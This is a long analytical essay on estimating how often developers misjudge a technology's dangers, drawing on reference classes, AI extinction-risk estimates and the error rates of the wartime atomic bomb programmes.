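The narrowest candidate is AI Impacts' list of five cases in which scientists considered whether their own research might end the world. The first atomic bomb, the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven and, after a pause, recombinant DNA experiments all went ahead without the feared disaster. The other two cases, AI and messages to extraterrestrials, remain open.

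The dispute about sending messages to extraterrestrial civilisations began around 2005, when some astronomers wanted to transmit as well as listen. Colleagues objected that a hostile civilisation might hear. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that an international body should decide whether to transmit, but it never took effect. A conference in 2015 ended without agreement, and transmissions continued until at least 2017. A response could take centuries to arrive, so nobody can yet judge whether the decision to transmit was right.

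None of the three settled cases ended in disaster. That count could not have been different, because if one of the projects had destroyed the world, nobody would be left to compile the list. This distortion of the record is an extreme case of observation selection.

The list also came from an informal search, and readers soon suggested additions, such as the quarantine of Apollo astronauts against possible lunar germs. More seriously, it includes only scientists who asked the question. Missed dangers may be more common among developers who never thought to ask. The chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants, for instance, did not suspect that the gases would damage the ozone layer.

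The cases can also be judged another way, because some scientists stated how much risk of extinction they would accept. According to AI Impacts, the highest limit came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his "might be as high as" 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimated chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5–10%, depending on the wording. Anyone who accepts both that estimate and Aaronson's limit has to call continued development an error, even if it ends well. This method can be used before the outcome is known, but it relies on disputed risk estimates.

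### Mass deaths since 1500

At the opposite extreme, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted disasters of every origin in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and estimated an annual chance of about 2% for events that kill 1% of humanity and 0.2% for those that kill 10%. The 0.2% rate, which amounts to a 5% chance over 25 years, reflects his finding that events ten times as deadly are roughly a tenth as frequent.

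These rates depend on where the count begins. The complete list has 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, and only six of them happened before 1500. Over the past two thousand years, the rate would be below 1% a year. Steinhardt plausibly attributes much of the difference to missing records, but the choice of period still more than doubles the rate. He also questions whether years are the right unit. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years, so if catastrophes become more frequent in proportion to economic growth, we should expect many more per decade now. He doesn't see that in the data so far.

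Steinhardt argues that the past is still relevant to modern technology. People have introduced many technologies and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, so he thinks a new one should not change the estimate much just by being new. He would change it more for a technology that resembles the things that did cause catastrophes and extinctions, such as new pathogens, invasive species and organised groups seeking power. He thinks AI does, because it can copy itself and people could train it to coordinate, so he adds 10 percentage points to the 5% chance over 25 years. That addition is a personal judgement, which means two-thirds of his final 15% estimate comes from the inside view.

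Even a perfect count of this kind would not measure how often developers err, because a famine can kill 1% of humanity without any developer making a decision about a dangerous technology.

### Newly dominant species and other analogies

Another approach is to combine several imperfect reference classes. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than people across most kinds of task. The paper estimates the chance that such a system would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. The extinction estimates for the first fifty years are as follows.

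| Class | What he estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out because of a more capable one | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance that asteroids, biological weapons and similar threats end humanity | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction from an invention that could have looked dangerous at the time | 3.9% | 2.8% |
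| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills eight billion people | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Share of cars, drugs and meat with a serious fault | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Weighted average | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly dominant species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. He also reduces the weight of estimates that largely repeat one another. The weights are his own judgement, and he put them in a spreadsheet so readers can change them.

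The two averages in the bottom row differ by a factor of more than 100. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates, while a geometric mean treats a tenfold difference the same at any scale. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean from odds. He first replaces any zero estimate with the smallest estimate above zero, a step called winsorising, because a single zero would otherwise make the average zero.

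The reference class problem also arises within each class, because the rate depends on which cases are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only relevant example. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the same extinctions give an average rate of about 6% across all eight species and 0.1% across the 450 or so species of primate.

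His class of threatening inventions is just as flexible. None of them caused human extinction, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many he counts. His formula gives 1/(2n + 2) for n inventions without an extinction. Grouping them into nine broad categories gives 5%, and counting about 80 of them separately gives 0.6%. He also decided which inventions would have looked threatening.

Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and estimates the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The estimates of AI's share of resources are higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. A large share would not necessarily be a disaster, since people might still decide what the AI did with it.

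He describes the work as rough, and it appears to contain mistakes. The geometric mean for existing AI systems is higher than the largest estimate he lists for that period, and the average for AI's future share of the economy is lower than the smallest. The exact averages are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that reasonable classes give estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

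### Hazardous industries and weapons programmes

Product defects are the only class in the table that directly measures developers' mistakes. Freitas-Groff considers this class one of the least informative for predicting extinction, but it is much more relevant to how often developers misjudge danger. He cites a study by Downing and colleagues of new drugs that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. About 32% had a safety problem that emerged after approval, and 1.35% left the market because of one. The company and the regulator had judged each of these drugs safe enough to sell. They were wrong about a third of the time if any later safety problem counts as an error, but only about one time in 75 if the drug had to leave the market.

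Cars show a similar range. About 58% of American car models are recalled within 50 years of production, and 8% are recalled over a defect that could kill. These figures also depend on how hard people look for defects. The share of cars with reported defects has risen over time, apparently because safety standards have become stricter. A careful industry could therefore have a higher recorded error rate than a careless one.

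Regulators list every drug they approve, and nuclear and space agencies keep records of reactors and launches, so the denominator for an error rate in these industries is well documented. But a company can test a drug on volunteers and improve a car after the first complaints. Developers whose first serious mistake could be irreversible don't have those opportunities, so their error rate may be higher than the rate for drugs or cars.

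National weapons programmes are closer in that respect, and they also involve secrecy and fear of a rival. Ord's comparison of the wartime atomic programmes has the further advantage that several teams worked on the same problems largely independently. Two of the four teams failed to see on their own that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, but this was one question among hundreds, and people remember it because it mattered.

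The neutron error concerned whether the weapon would work, not whether it was safe. A team that makes this kind of mistake will probably discover it when the design fails, but a mistaken belief about safety can persist for years if no accident exposes it. Adding later nuclear programmes would make the class larger without solving this problem. Their teams also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, so their judgements were less independent.

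### The argument that AI has no usable class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that none of these classes can supply a usable probability of extinction from AI. They start from the political premise that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so an official who relies on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. They see three possible sources: the record of similar events, a theory of how the event would happen, and a forecaster's judgement.

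Past events are a good guide to a new one only if a similar process produces it. They work very well for predicting coin tosses and well enough for car accidents, where using different data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to predict, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends comparing even these with similar past events. Greece's possible departure from the euro in 2015 had no precedent, but it could count as a failed negotiation or as a country's withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is far more unusual than any of Tetlock's examples. They argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

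They acknowledge that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", which leaves room for disagreement about where a class stops being useful. Critics of reference classes complain of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps producing classes that favour its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that collecting them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For instance, only the fate of large animals after humans arrived gives a chance of extinction well above a third. This is a good defence of using classes to start a discussion, but his results run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a range so wide that it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about using them to set policy.

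Researchers can sometimes use theory to estimate a risk that has no historical precedent. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small ones and use physics to estimate the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but those estimates, even if right, don't address loss of control.

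Forecasters then have to rely on their own judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

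We can't tell which forecasters to believe from their records on other questions, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. To have a 95% chance of showing that the more accurate forecaster is better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

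In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends assigning probabilities to unique events, partly because they let people express their expectations more precisely and reason about matters that lack a clear reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions, but not to the probabilities in principle. Greater precision doesn't answer that objection, because it doesn't make a belief better supported.

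A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if the evidence is too weak to show that the risk is high, it also seems too weak to support their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but that is a view about political authority and does not follow from the uncertainty. Drug regulation puts the burden on developers, who must show that a product is safe before selling it. Under that rule, the same ignorance about AI would favour waiting.

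### Whether the objection covers developers' errors

Estimating how often developers misjudge danger is a more modest aim than estimating the chance of extinction. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum multiplies the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, by the probability that it would do at least as much harm as the collapse of civilisation. Developers' error rates help to estimate how likely the initial event is, but they give almost no information about whether it would destroy civilisation. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about past disasters concern outcomes on that scale.

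Several of their other objections depend on extinction being rare, unprecedented and impossible to check afterwards, but errors of judgement are common enough to measure. If developers were wrong 10% of the time, a random sample of 200 decisions would usually show an error rate between 6% and 14%. Many past decisions also have known outcomes, although which ones count as wrong still depends on the standard used.

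The narrower aim also better meets their requirement that similar processes produce the old and new events. People who build AI and people who build reactors both have to interpret incomplete tests, often while facing deadlines and relying on colleagues who want the project to succeed, even though the machines themselves may have little in common. If those conditions cause errors, the record of one industry is some evidence about another. Differences between the technologies weaken that evidence, and how much they weaken it is an empirical question. The objection therefore limits the use of historical error rates but doesn't rule it out.

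Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. This is true of a model considered alone, but the record of how often similar models have been wrong may help with that estimate.

However, an error rate can't be turned directly into a chance of extinction. Suppose developers are wrong in 10% of their safety judgements, and each error has somewhere between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in a million chance of ending civilisation. The risk per judgement is then between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. More historical research could make the 10% more accurate but would do little to narrow that range. Anyone who used the result to justify a costly policy would still have to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

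### Choosing a class

The analyst should choose the class of comparable episodes before counting their outcomes. Otherwise, an analyst can get a low error rate by listing atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA and the Brookhaven collider, or a high one by listing *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, without misstating any case. A written rule, such as "every new type of reactor that a national regulator licensed between 1960 and 1990", makes this selection harder. Since most researchers already know how the famous cases ended, the rule should also bring in projects they have never heard of.

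The episodes in the class should also share the causes of error likely to affect the new case, even if the technologies look different. A comparison of extinction rates shows how to test whether a supposed cause matters. Freitas-Groff reports that humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, but 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where people had lived for much longer. A single rate for all these continents would hide this difference in risk.

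Researchers could do the same with developers by comparing projects that had an independent safety review with projects that didn't. If the error rates were similar, they could combine the groups and have more cases. If the rates differed, they would need to use the rate from the group that the new case resembled.

Finally, the set of comparable episodes has to include successes as well as catastrophes. Estimating the rate of false alarms, where decision-makers stopped a project that was safe, also requires including the projects they stopped. Regulators and space agencies keep fairly complete lists of what they approved or launched, but projects that a company abandoned privately may leave no public record. Missed dangers will therefore usually be easier to count than false alarms.

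No class of episodes does well on every test. Drug approvals are fully listed, and researchers can choose which years to study before looking at the outcomes, but drugs go through human trials that have no equivalent for a device that might ignite the atmosphere. Wartime bomb programmes shared more of the pressures of other races to build a dangerous technology, but there were only a handful. Reporting a separate rate for each class would let readers see how much the estimate depends on the choice of class.

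## Estimating a rate from a few cases

The wartime bomb programmes are a convenient example of how to turn a handful of cases into a rate. Ord's history describes how four countries answered two technical questions that they all faced: whether graphite would work as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and whether a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. His account gives these verdicts.

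| Country | Graphite as a moderator | Fast neutrons for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Right | Wrong until the British explained it |
| Soviet Union | Right | Right |
| United Kingdom | Wrong until the Americans explained it | Right |
| Germany | Wrong | Apparently never considered them |

If Germany's omission counts as an error, four of the eight judgements were wrong, a rate of 50%. None of the four caused a global catastrophe, so none of the eight judgements was a catastrophic error. Several of the verdicts are disputable, and changing them would change the rate.

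### Checking the verdicts

In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how strongly Siemens graphite absorbed neutrons. He burned a sample, measured the ash's absorption, and attributed the rest to carbon. His figure for carbon was 7.5 millibarns (a millibarn is a unit for how readily a nucleus captures a neutron). He concluded that even the purest commercial carbon could hardly serve as a moderator. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, put the true figure at about 3.2 millibarns.

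They argue that Bothe's practical conclusion was nevertheless correct. The Siemens graphite contained boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, and some of it escaped when he burned the sample. This graphite had more boron than any that Enrico Fermi's American team considered, and Germany was short of the coke needed to make a purer kind. Bothe may therefore have been right about German graphite, even though he was wrong about carbon.

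Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, consider the rejection of graphite scientifically unconvincing and think it delayed the Germans by two years. They cite letters from 1947 in which Heisenberg and Siemens discussed whether the company could have made purer graphite, which it apparently could have done without difficulty. They also cite a 1980 analysis by the reactor expert Lothar Koester, who found that the experiment would have been possible with more graphite even if Bothe's figure had been right. Park and colleagues agree with them on the measurement but disagree about the decision to reject graphite. They suggest that the Siemens manager had in mind a heat treatment that removes metals but not boron, and add that a reactor using Siemens graphite would have been impractically large.

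The Soviet verdict has the opposite problem. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in 1940. But they wrongly concluded that a graphite reactor needed enriched uranium, because they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, which don't work with natural uranium. They corrected this in 1943, after spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium.

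The Americans were partly lucky. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, scientists at Columbia University had concluded by June 1940 that graphite and uranium probably offered the easiest chain reaction. Two months earlier, Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern figure. Park and colleagues think the experiment gave this number only because its flaws hid the effect of impurities. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns. In February 1941, Leo Szilard, who worked with Fermi, still thought beryllium or heavy water was more promising than graphite. Graphite became practical after physicists learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania.

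The evidence for the British error is thin. Ord cites no source for it, and Wikipedia's *Nuclear graphite* says that the British dismissed the purest graphite then on sale because it contained boron and cadmium. If so, they judged the available graphite correctly.

The verdicts on fast neutrons are more secure. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls analysed a fast-neutron bomb in Britain in February 1940, and Ord cites a history of the Soviet programme as evidence that it discovered the idea independently. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant received a draft British report in July 1941 explaining that purified uranium-235 could fission with fast neutrons. Popp and de Klerk found that the German army still did not recognise the need for fast neutrons in its 1942 report on the uranium project. Bethe (2000), in *The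 German Uranium Project*, concluded from recordings of captured German scientists that in 1945 Heisenberg did not know how to calculate a bomb's critical mass.

Whether the German omission was an error depends on why it happened. Popp and de Klerk argue that the scientists deliberately avoided work that might have interested politicians in a bomb. If the scientists never tried to answer the question, they made no judgement that could be wrong, and the total should be seven.

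A lenient coder could drop that entry and accept the practical case for the German and British decisions on graphite. Only the American mistake about neutrons would remain, giving one error in seven, or 14%. A strict coder could mark an answer wrong if either the measurement or the conclusion was faulty. All four countries would then fail on graphite, and the same historical record would give six errors in eight, or 75%.

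The count also leaves out Japan, the fifth country that tried to build a bomb. Its programme quickly grew to about 100 researchers, but Ord does not report how they answered either question. Adding Japan would make the error rate 40% if its researchers got both questions right and 60% if they got both wrong.

Other questions are missing too. Every team quickly recognised that heavy water was a good moderator, so including that question for the same four countries would lower the rate to four in twelve, or 33%. Ord discusses graphite and fast neutrons in a passage about the danger of not rechecking assumptions, and all its examples are mistakes. Questions chosen from such a passage will produce a high error rate even if the teams were usually right.

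### From a count to an estimate

Suppose for now that the eight verdicts are correct and representative. The simplest estimate of the error rate is k/n, where k is the number of errors and n is the number of judgements. This gives 50% for errors of any kind and 0% for catastrophic ones. The 0% is hard to believe, since eight judgements without a catastrophic error can't show that one is impossible.

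Laplace's rule of succession avoids an estimate of zero by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the record, so the estimated rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The formula follows from assuming that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, then updating on the cases and taking the average. It gives 5/10, or 50%, for four errors in eight judgements, and 1/10, or 10%, for no catastrophes in eight.

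That starting assumption is called a prior. Statisticians often prefer one proposed by Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. It adds half an error and half a success, so the estimate becomes (k + ½)/(n + 1). Four errors in eight again give 50%, but no catastrophes in eight give about 5.6%. Freitas-Groff's 1/(2n + 2), which he used for inventions that had not caused extinction, is the same formula with k set to zero.

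An upper bound shows how high the rate could be without making the record surprising. If each judgement independently had a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of eight judgements without one would be (1 − p)⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 31%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 31%, because that claim would require a prior.

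| Method | Four errors in eight | No catastrophes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 50% | 0% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 50% | 5.6% |
| Laplace's rule | 50% | 10% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 81% | 31% |

The first three methods agree on 50% partly by coincidence. Jeffreys' and Laplace's priors are both centred on 50%, so they pull every estimate towards it, and the raw share in this record is already 50%. With one error in eight, the raw share would be 12.5%, Jeffreys' estimate 16.7% and Laplace's 20%. The agreement also makes the 50% look more precise than it is. A standard two-sided 95% interval for four errors in eight runs from about 16% to 84%.

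### How far the prior drives the answer

Laplace used his rule to calculate the chance that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood the motion of the planets would put the chance much higher. An analyst who knows something about a technology may likewise have good reason to use a different prior.

A prior belief might be equivalent to having seen one error in 98 earlier judgements. Adding Laplace's one imaginary error and one imaginary success gives the formula (k + 2)/(n + 100). The estimate would then be 5.6% after four errors in eight cases, and 1.9% after none. The eight cases have hardly any influence because the prior counts as 100 cases. Whether the prior should be that large depends on where the earlier judgements came from.

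More data reduce the influence of the prior, but its relative effect can persist when no catastrophe has been observed. With 400 errors in 800 judgements, even this analyst would estimate about 45%. With no catastrophes in 800 judgements, Laplace's rule gives 0.12% and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.06%. Both estimates are small, but the first is twice the second, and it still would be after eight million judgements without a catastrophe. For an outcome as bad as extinction, a factor of two in the probability could matter.

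More basically, the eight judgements may not belong in the denominator for catastrophes, because a mistake about graphite might delay a reactor but could hardly destroy the world by itself. If none of the eight belongs there, n is zero and both formulas give 50%, the average of the prior. The 10% and 5.6% therefore illustrate the arithmetic, but they are not estimates of how often bomb designers would have caused a global catastrophe.

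### Counting judgements, countries or programmes

The error rate is higher if we count by country. The United States, Britain and Germany each made at least one of the errors, so the rate is three countries in four. The American and British programmes later effectively merged, and if we count them as one, the rate is two programmes in three. If we count the whole race as a single case, the rate is one in one.

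| Unit | Cases with an error | No catastrophes: Laplace's rule | No catastrophes: 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 4 of 8 (50%) | 10% | 31% |
| Country | 3 of 4 (75%) | 17% | 53% |
| Programme | 2 of 3 (67%) | 20% | 63% |
| Race | 1 of 1 (100%) | 33% | 95% |

The share of cases with an error can differ between races and judgements without contradiction, but Laplace's rule also gives inconsistent forecasts for the same future race depending on which we count. If we treat the past race as one case without a catastrophe, the chance that the next race will include one is 33%. If we treat it as eight judgements, none of them catastrophic, the chance that at least one of the next eight will be catastrophic is 47%. The forecasts differ because the rule assumes that every possible rate is equally likely, and assuming this about the rate per judgement is not the same as assuming it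 about the rate per race.

The rate also depends on whether we count errors that someone later corrected. The British and Americans each fixed the other's mistake, so only Germany's two errors persisted. If we count only persistent errors, the rate is two in eight judgements, or one in three programmes. A count of initial errors measures how well the teams reasoned, while a count of persistent errors also depends on whether anyone outside a team could correct its mistakes.

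Even a country may be too large to treat as a single case. The German project employed fewer than 100 people in 22 institutes across 12 cities, and they seldom exchanged results. Three months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported that the graphite did contain boron, but Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. Recording a single German judgement on graphite would leave out Hanle's finding.

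### When errors come together

The estimators treat each decision as independent of the others. If a project depends on 50 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the decisions are all right or all wrong together, because they rely on one shared assumption, the chance is only 1%. The average number of errors is 0.5 in both cases, because when the linked decisions fail, all 50 are wrong at once.

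Most projects are somewhere in between. If the 50 decisions fall into ten independent groups, and the five in each group are either all right or all wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10%. Dependence therefore makes a project less likely to contain an error, but more likely to contain many if it contains any. This is dangerous for a developer who relies on several safeguards that share an assumption, because a mistake in that assumption could disable them all.

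The American and German bomb programmes were hostile and worked in secret, but they were linked in this way because their physicists had read the same journals. To calculate how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, the physicists first needed to know how strongly it scatters them. Fermi, Heisenberg and Bothe all used roughly the same scattering figure, which Columbia had published in 1935. It was about a fifth too low, so the American and German measurements of absorption were all wrong by roughly 20%. Researchers at Cambridge had published a better figure, and Bothe used an average of the two in 1944.

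Scientists in the American and German projects also reasoned alike. Fermi burned a sample of American graphite within two weeks of Bothe's experiment, and he too found that the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as he expected. Szilard suspected that boron had escaped as vapour. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon company who had measured the boron in the same graphite, rejected the idea on theoretical grounds, much as Bothe had dismissed the possibility of boron. Scientists did not fully understand how the boron escaped until the 1950s.

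A single wrong assumption could also produce several wrong judgements within one country. Because Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures, they ruled out both graphite and heavy water for reactors using natural uranium. Recording these as two independent errors would count the same mistake twice.

Judgements that depend on one another carry less information than independent ones. If every pair has the same correlation r, then n judgements carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the eight judgements are equivalent to fewer than two. Two independent judgements without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of 78%, compared with 31% for eight. Nobody has measured the correlation for the bomb programmes, so the value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

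### What famous failures can show

Writers who argue that experts are poor judges of new technology often cite the same few stories. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used both stories, and Ord later used them in *The Precipice*. Both writers also cited Fermi, who called a chain reaction a remote possibility.

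*Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird's reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, questions how clearly these stories show experts failing. Szilard was reacting to Rutherford's dismissal, which had annoyed him, so the prediction helped cause its own failure. Rutherford may even have been trying to discourage work on a weapon. Wright reported his own remark in a speech seven years later, and he may have exaggerated it or originally said it in frustration. Aird agrees with many of Ord and Yudkowsky's conclusions but thinks the cases support them less clearly than the two writers imply.

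His more general objection applies even if every story is accurate. Suppose experts have made 10,000 forecasts about technology. If 1% of them failed badly, there are 100 failures to choose from, and if 99% failed, there are 9,900. A writer looking for four striking examples will find them either way, so the examples show that such failures happen but are almost no evidence of how often. A random sample would be far more informative, because the chance that four randomly chosen forecasts all failed would be 96% at the higher rate and one in 100 million at the lower.

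Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, replied in the comments on *Failures in technology forecasting?* that even hand-picked cases can be informative if the set they come from is small. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of them did so. He thought both might belong in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%. Aird accepted the point.

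The argument is sound as long as being surprising didn't make an advance more likely to be listed. People may remember an invention as important partly because it astonished them, in which case the list would contain too many surprising advances. The result is also only a minimum, since nobody has checked the other 98 for surprises.

We can apply the same reasoning to the bomb programmes. Ord's chart of the steps towards a bomb includes about fourteen technical problems, such as separating isotopes and designing an implosion bomb. If four countries had each made one judgement on every problem, there would be 56 judgements, and the four errors would be about 7% of them. Ord also describes the Soviet and German mistakes about reactor layout and the American and Soviet failure to rethink their centrifuge designs, which brings the total to eight errors, or 14%. Some countries never reached some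 of the problems, so there were fewer than 56 judgements and the share is higher. There may also be errors that Ord doesn't mention. If the eight verdicts are right, 14% is easier to defend as a minimum than 50% is as an estimate.

Another commenter objected that Aird was giving critics too many ways to excuse a failed prediction. If we can always say that an expert was joking, provoking a rival or speaking loosely, then no expert is ever wrong. Defenders of Bothe could face the same objection. Park and colleagues base their defence on wartime documents and new calculations, which is better than a convenient excuse, but they examined this decision because it was notorious. A fair count would examine successful decisions just as closely, and some of those, like Fermi's measurement in 1940, might have been lucky.

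### A protocol for counting

A researcher who wanted a reliable rate would start with a sampling frame, a complete list of the cases that could be counted. For the bomb programmes, the list could pair each of Ord's fourteen problems with each of the five countries, including Japan, for a total of 70 entries. For Germany alone, a researcher could instead draw reports at random from the 394 wartime papers that an American mission saved. Either list would include routine judgements that nobody has written about, but lost documents would be missing from both.

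The frame also has to contain enough cases to answer the question. To estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 independent judgements. To bring the upper bound on the rate of catastrophic error down to 1%, they need 299 in a row without a catastrophe. For an upper bound of one in a million, they would need about three million, which is more than the history of any single technology could supply.

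Next, the researcher should write the coding rules before reading the files. The rules must specify which standard of error applies and whether it concerns the measurement, the conclusion or the decision. They should also give a date for each judgement, because the American verdict on fast neutrons changed in 1941. They should cover questions that a team never considered and mistakes that an outsider corrected. A choice may not reveal a belief. Ord treats the German use of uranium layers as a mistake about the best design, while Popp and de Klerk say that Heisenberg kept flat plates because they made the calculations easier.

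Coders should not know the outcomes of the cases they judge. They could read the American and German graphite reports from January 1941 with the names, countries and later events removed. They would see two teams burning graphite, finding less absorption than they expected and struggling to explain it. A coder who knew that one team went on to build the first reactor might easily judge its work more kindly. Complete blinding is difficult with famous events because a physicist may recognise the experiments. It would help to recruit people who don't know the history.

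The coders should also work mainly from documents written at the time. Heisenberg said in a 1967 interview that air between Bothe's graphite blocks had spoiled the measurement. Park and colleagues calculated that even 1% air would have more than doubled the absorption, which does not match Bothe's data. A coder who relied on the interview would have recorded the wrong cause for the error and might have blamed the wrong person.

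At least two people should code every case separately, because coders can reach the same total while disagreeing about individual cases. Suppose one coder accepts the eight original verdicts. Another judges graphite by each country's practical conclusion, so she reverses two of them, marking Germany right and the Soviet Union wrong. Both count four errors in eight, but they agree on only six cases, or 75%. Two people who each marked half the cases wrong at random would agree on 50% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researcher should run this test on a few trial cases, rewrite any rule that the coders interpret differently, and then give them new cases for the actual count.

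## How often safety calculations turn out wrong

The mistakes about graphite and neutrons affected whether a bomb would work. Physicists of the same generation also had to work out whether testing one might destroy the world, and they correctly concluded that it would not. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, badly underestimated the power of the hydrogen bomb tested as Castle Bravo in 1954. Writers on catastrophic risk often compare these two calculations when asking how far to trust a scientist's assurance that an experiment is safe.

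### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the heated air might fuse and release enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too, until the reaction spread around the planet. Hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the reaction would not run away.

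Hans Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely" and said he thought Teller soon agreed. Ord explains that the danger had seemed possible only because Teller's first assumptions were too pessimistic.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first test. At each temperature, they compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei add energy to the hot air with the rate at which its electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about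 1.6, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's abstract, which adds that even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the electrons would lose further energy by scattering light.

Bethe (1946) published a simpler argument the same year. A bomb carries so much inert material that it heats the surrounding air or water to only about a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees. Even there, protons take millions of years to use up the carbon, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Bethe concluded that the bombs were "safe by enormous margins", but he treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because estimates of their internal temperature also came from theory.

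### Whether the physicists were right by accident

Wiescher and Langanke explain that the physicists had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. For the 1946 report, Teller and his co-authors deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei fused whenever they touched, and then allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. This published history contradicts an unsourced story circulating online, which claims that the physicists relied on measurements that were wrong by a factor of about a thousand and were lucky that the true values made ignition less likely.

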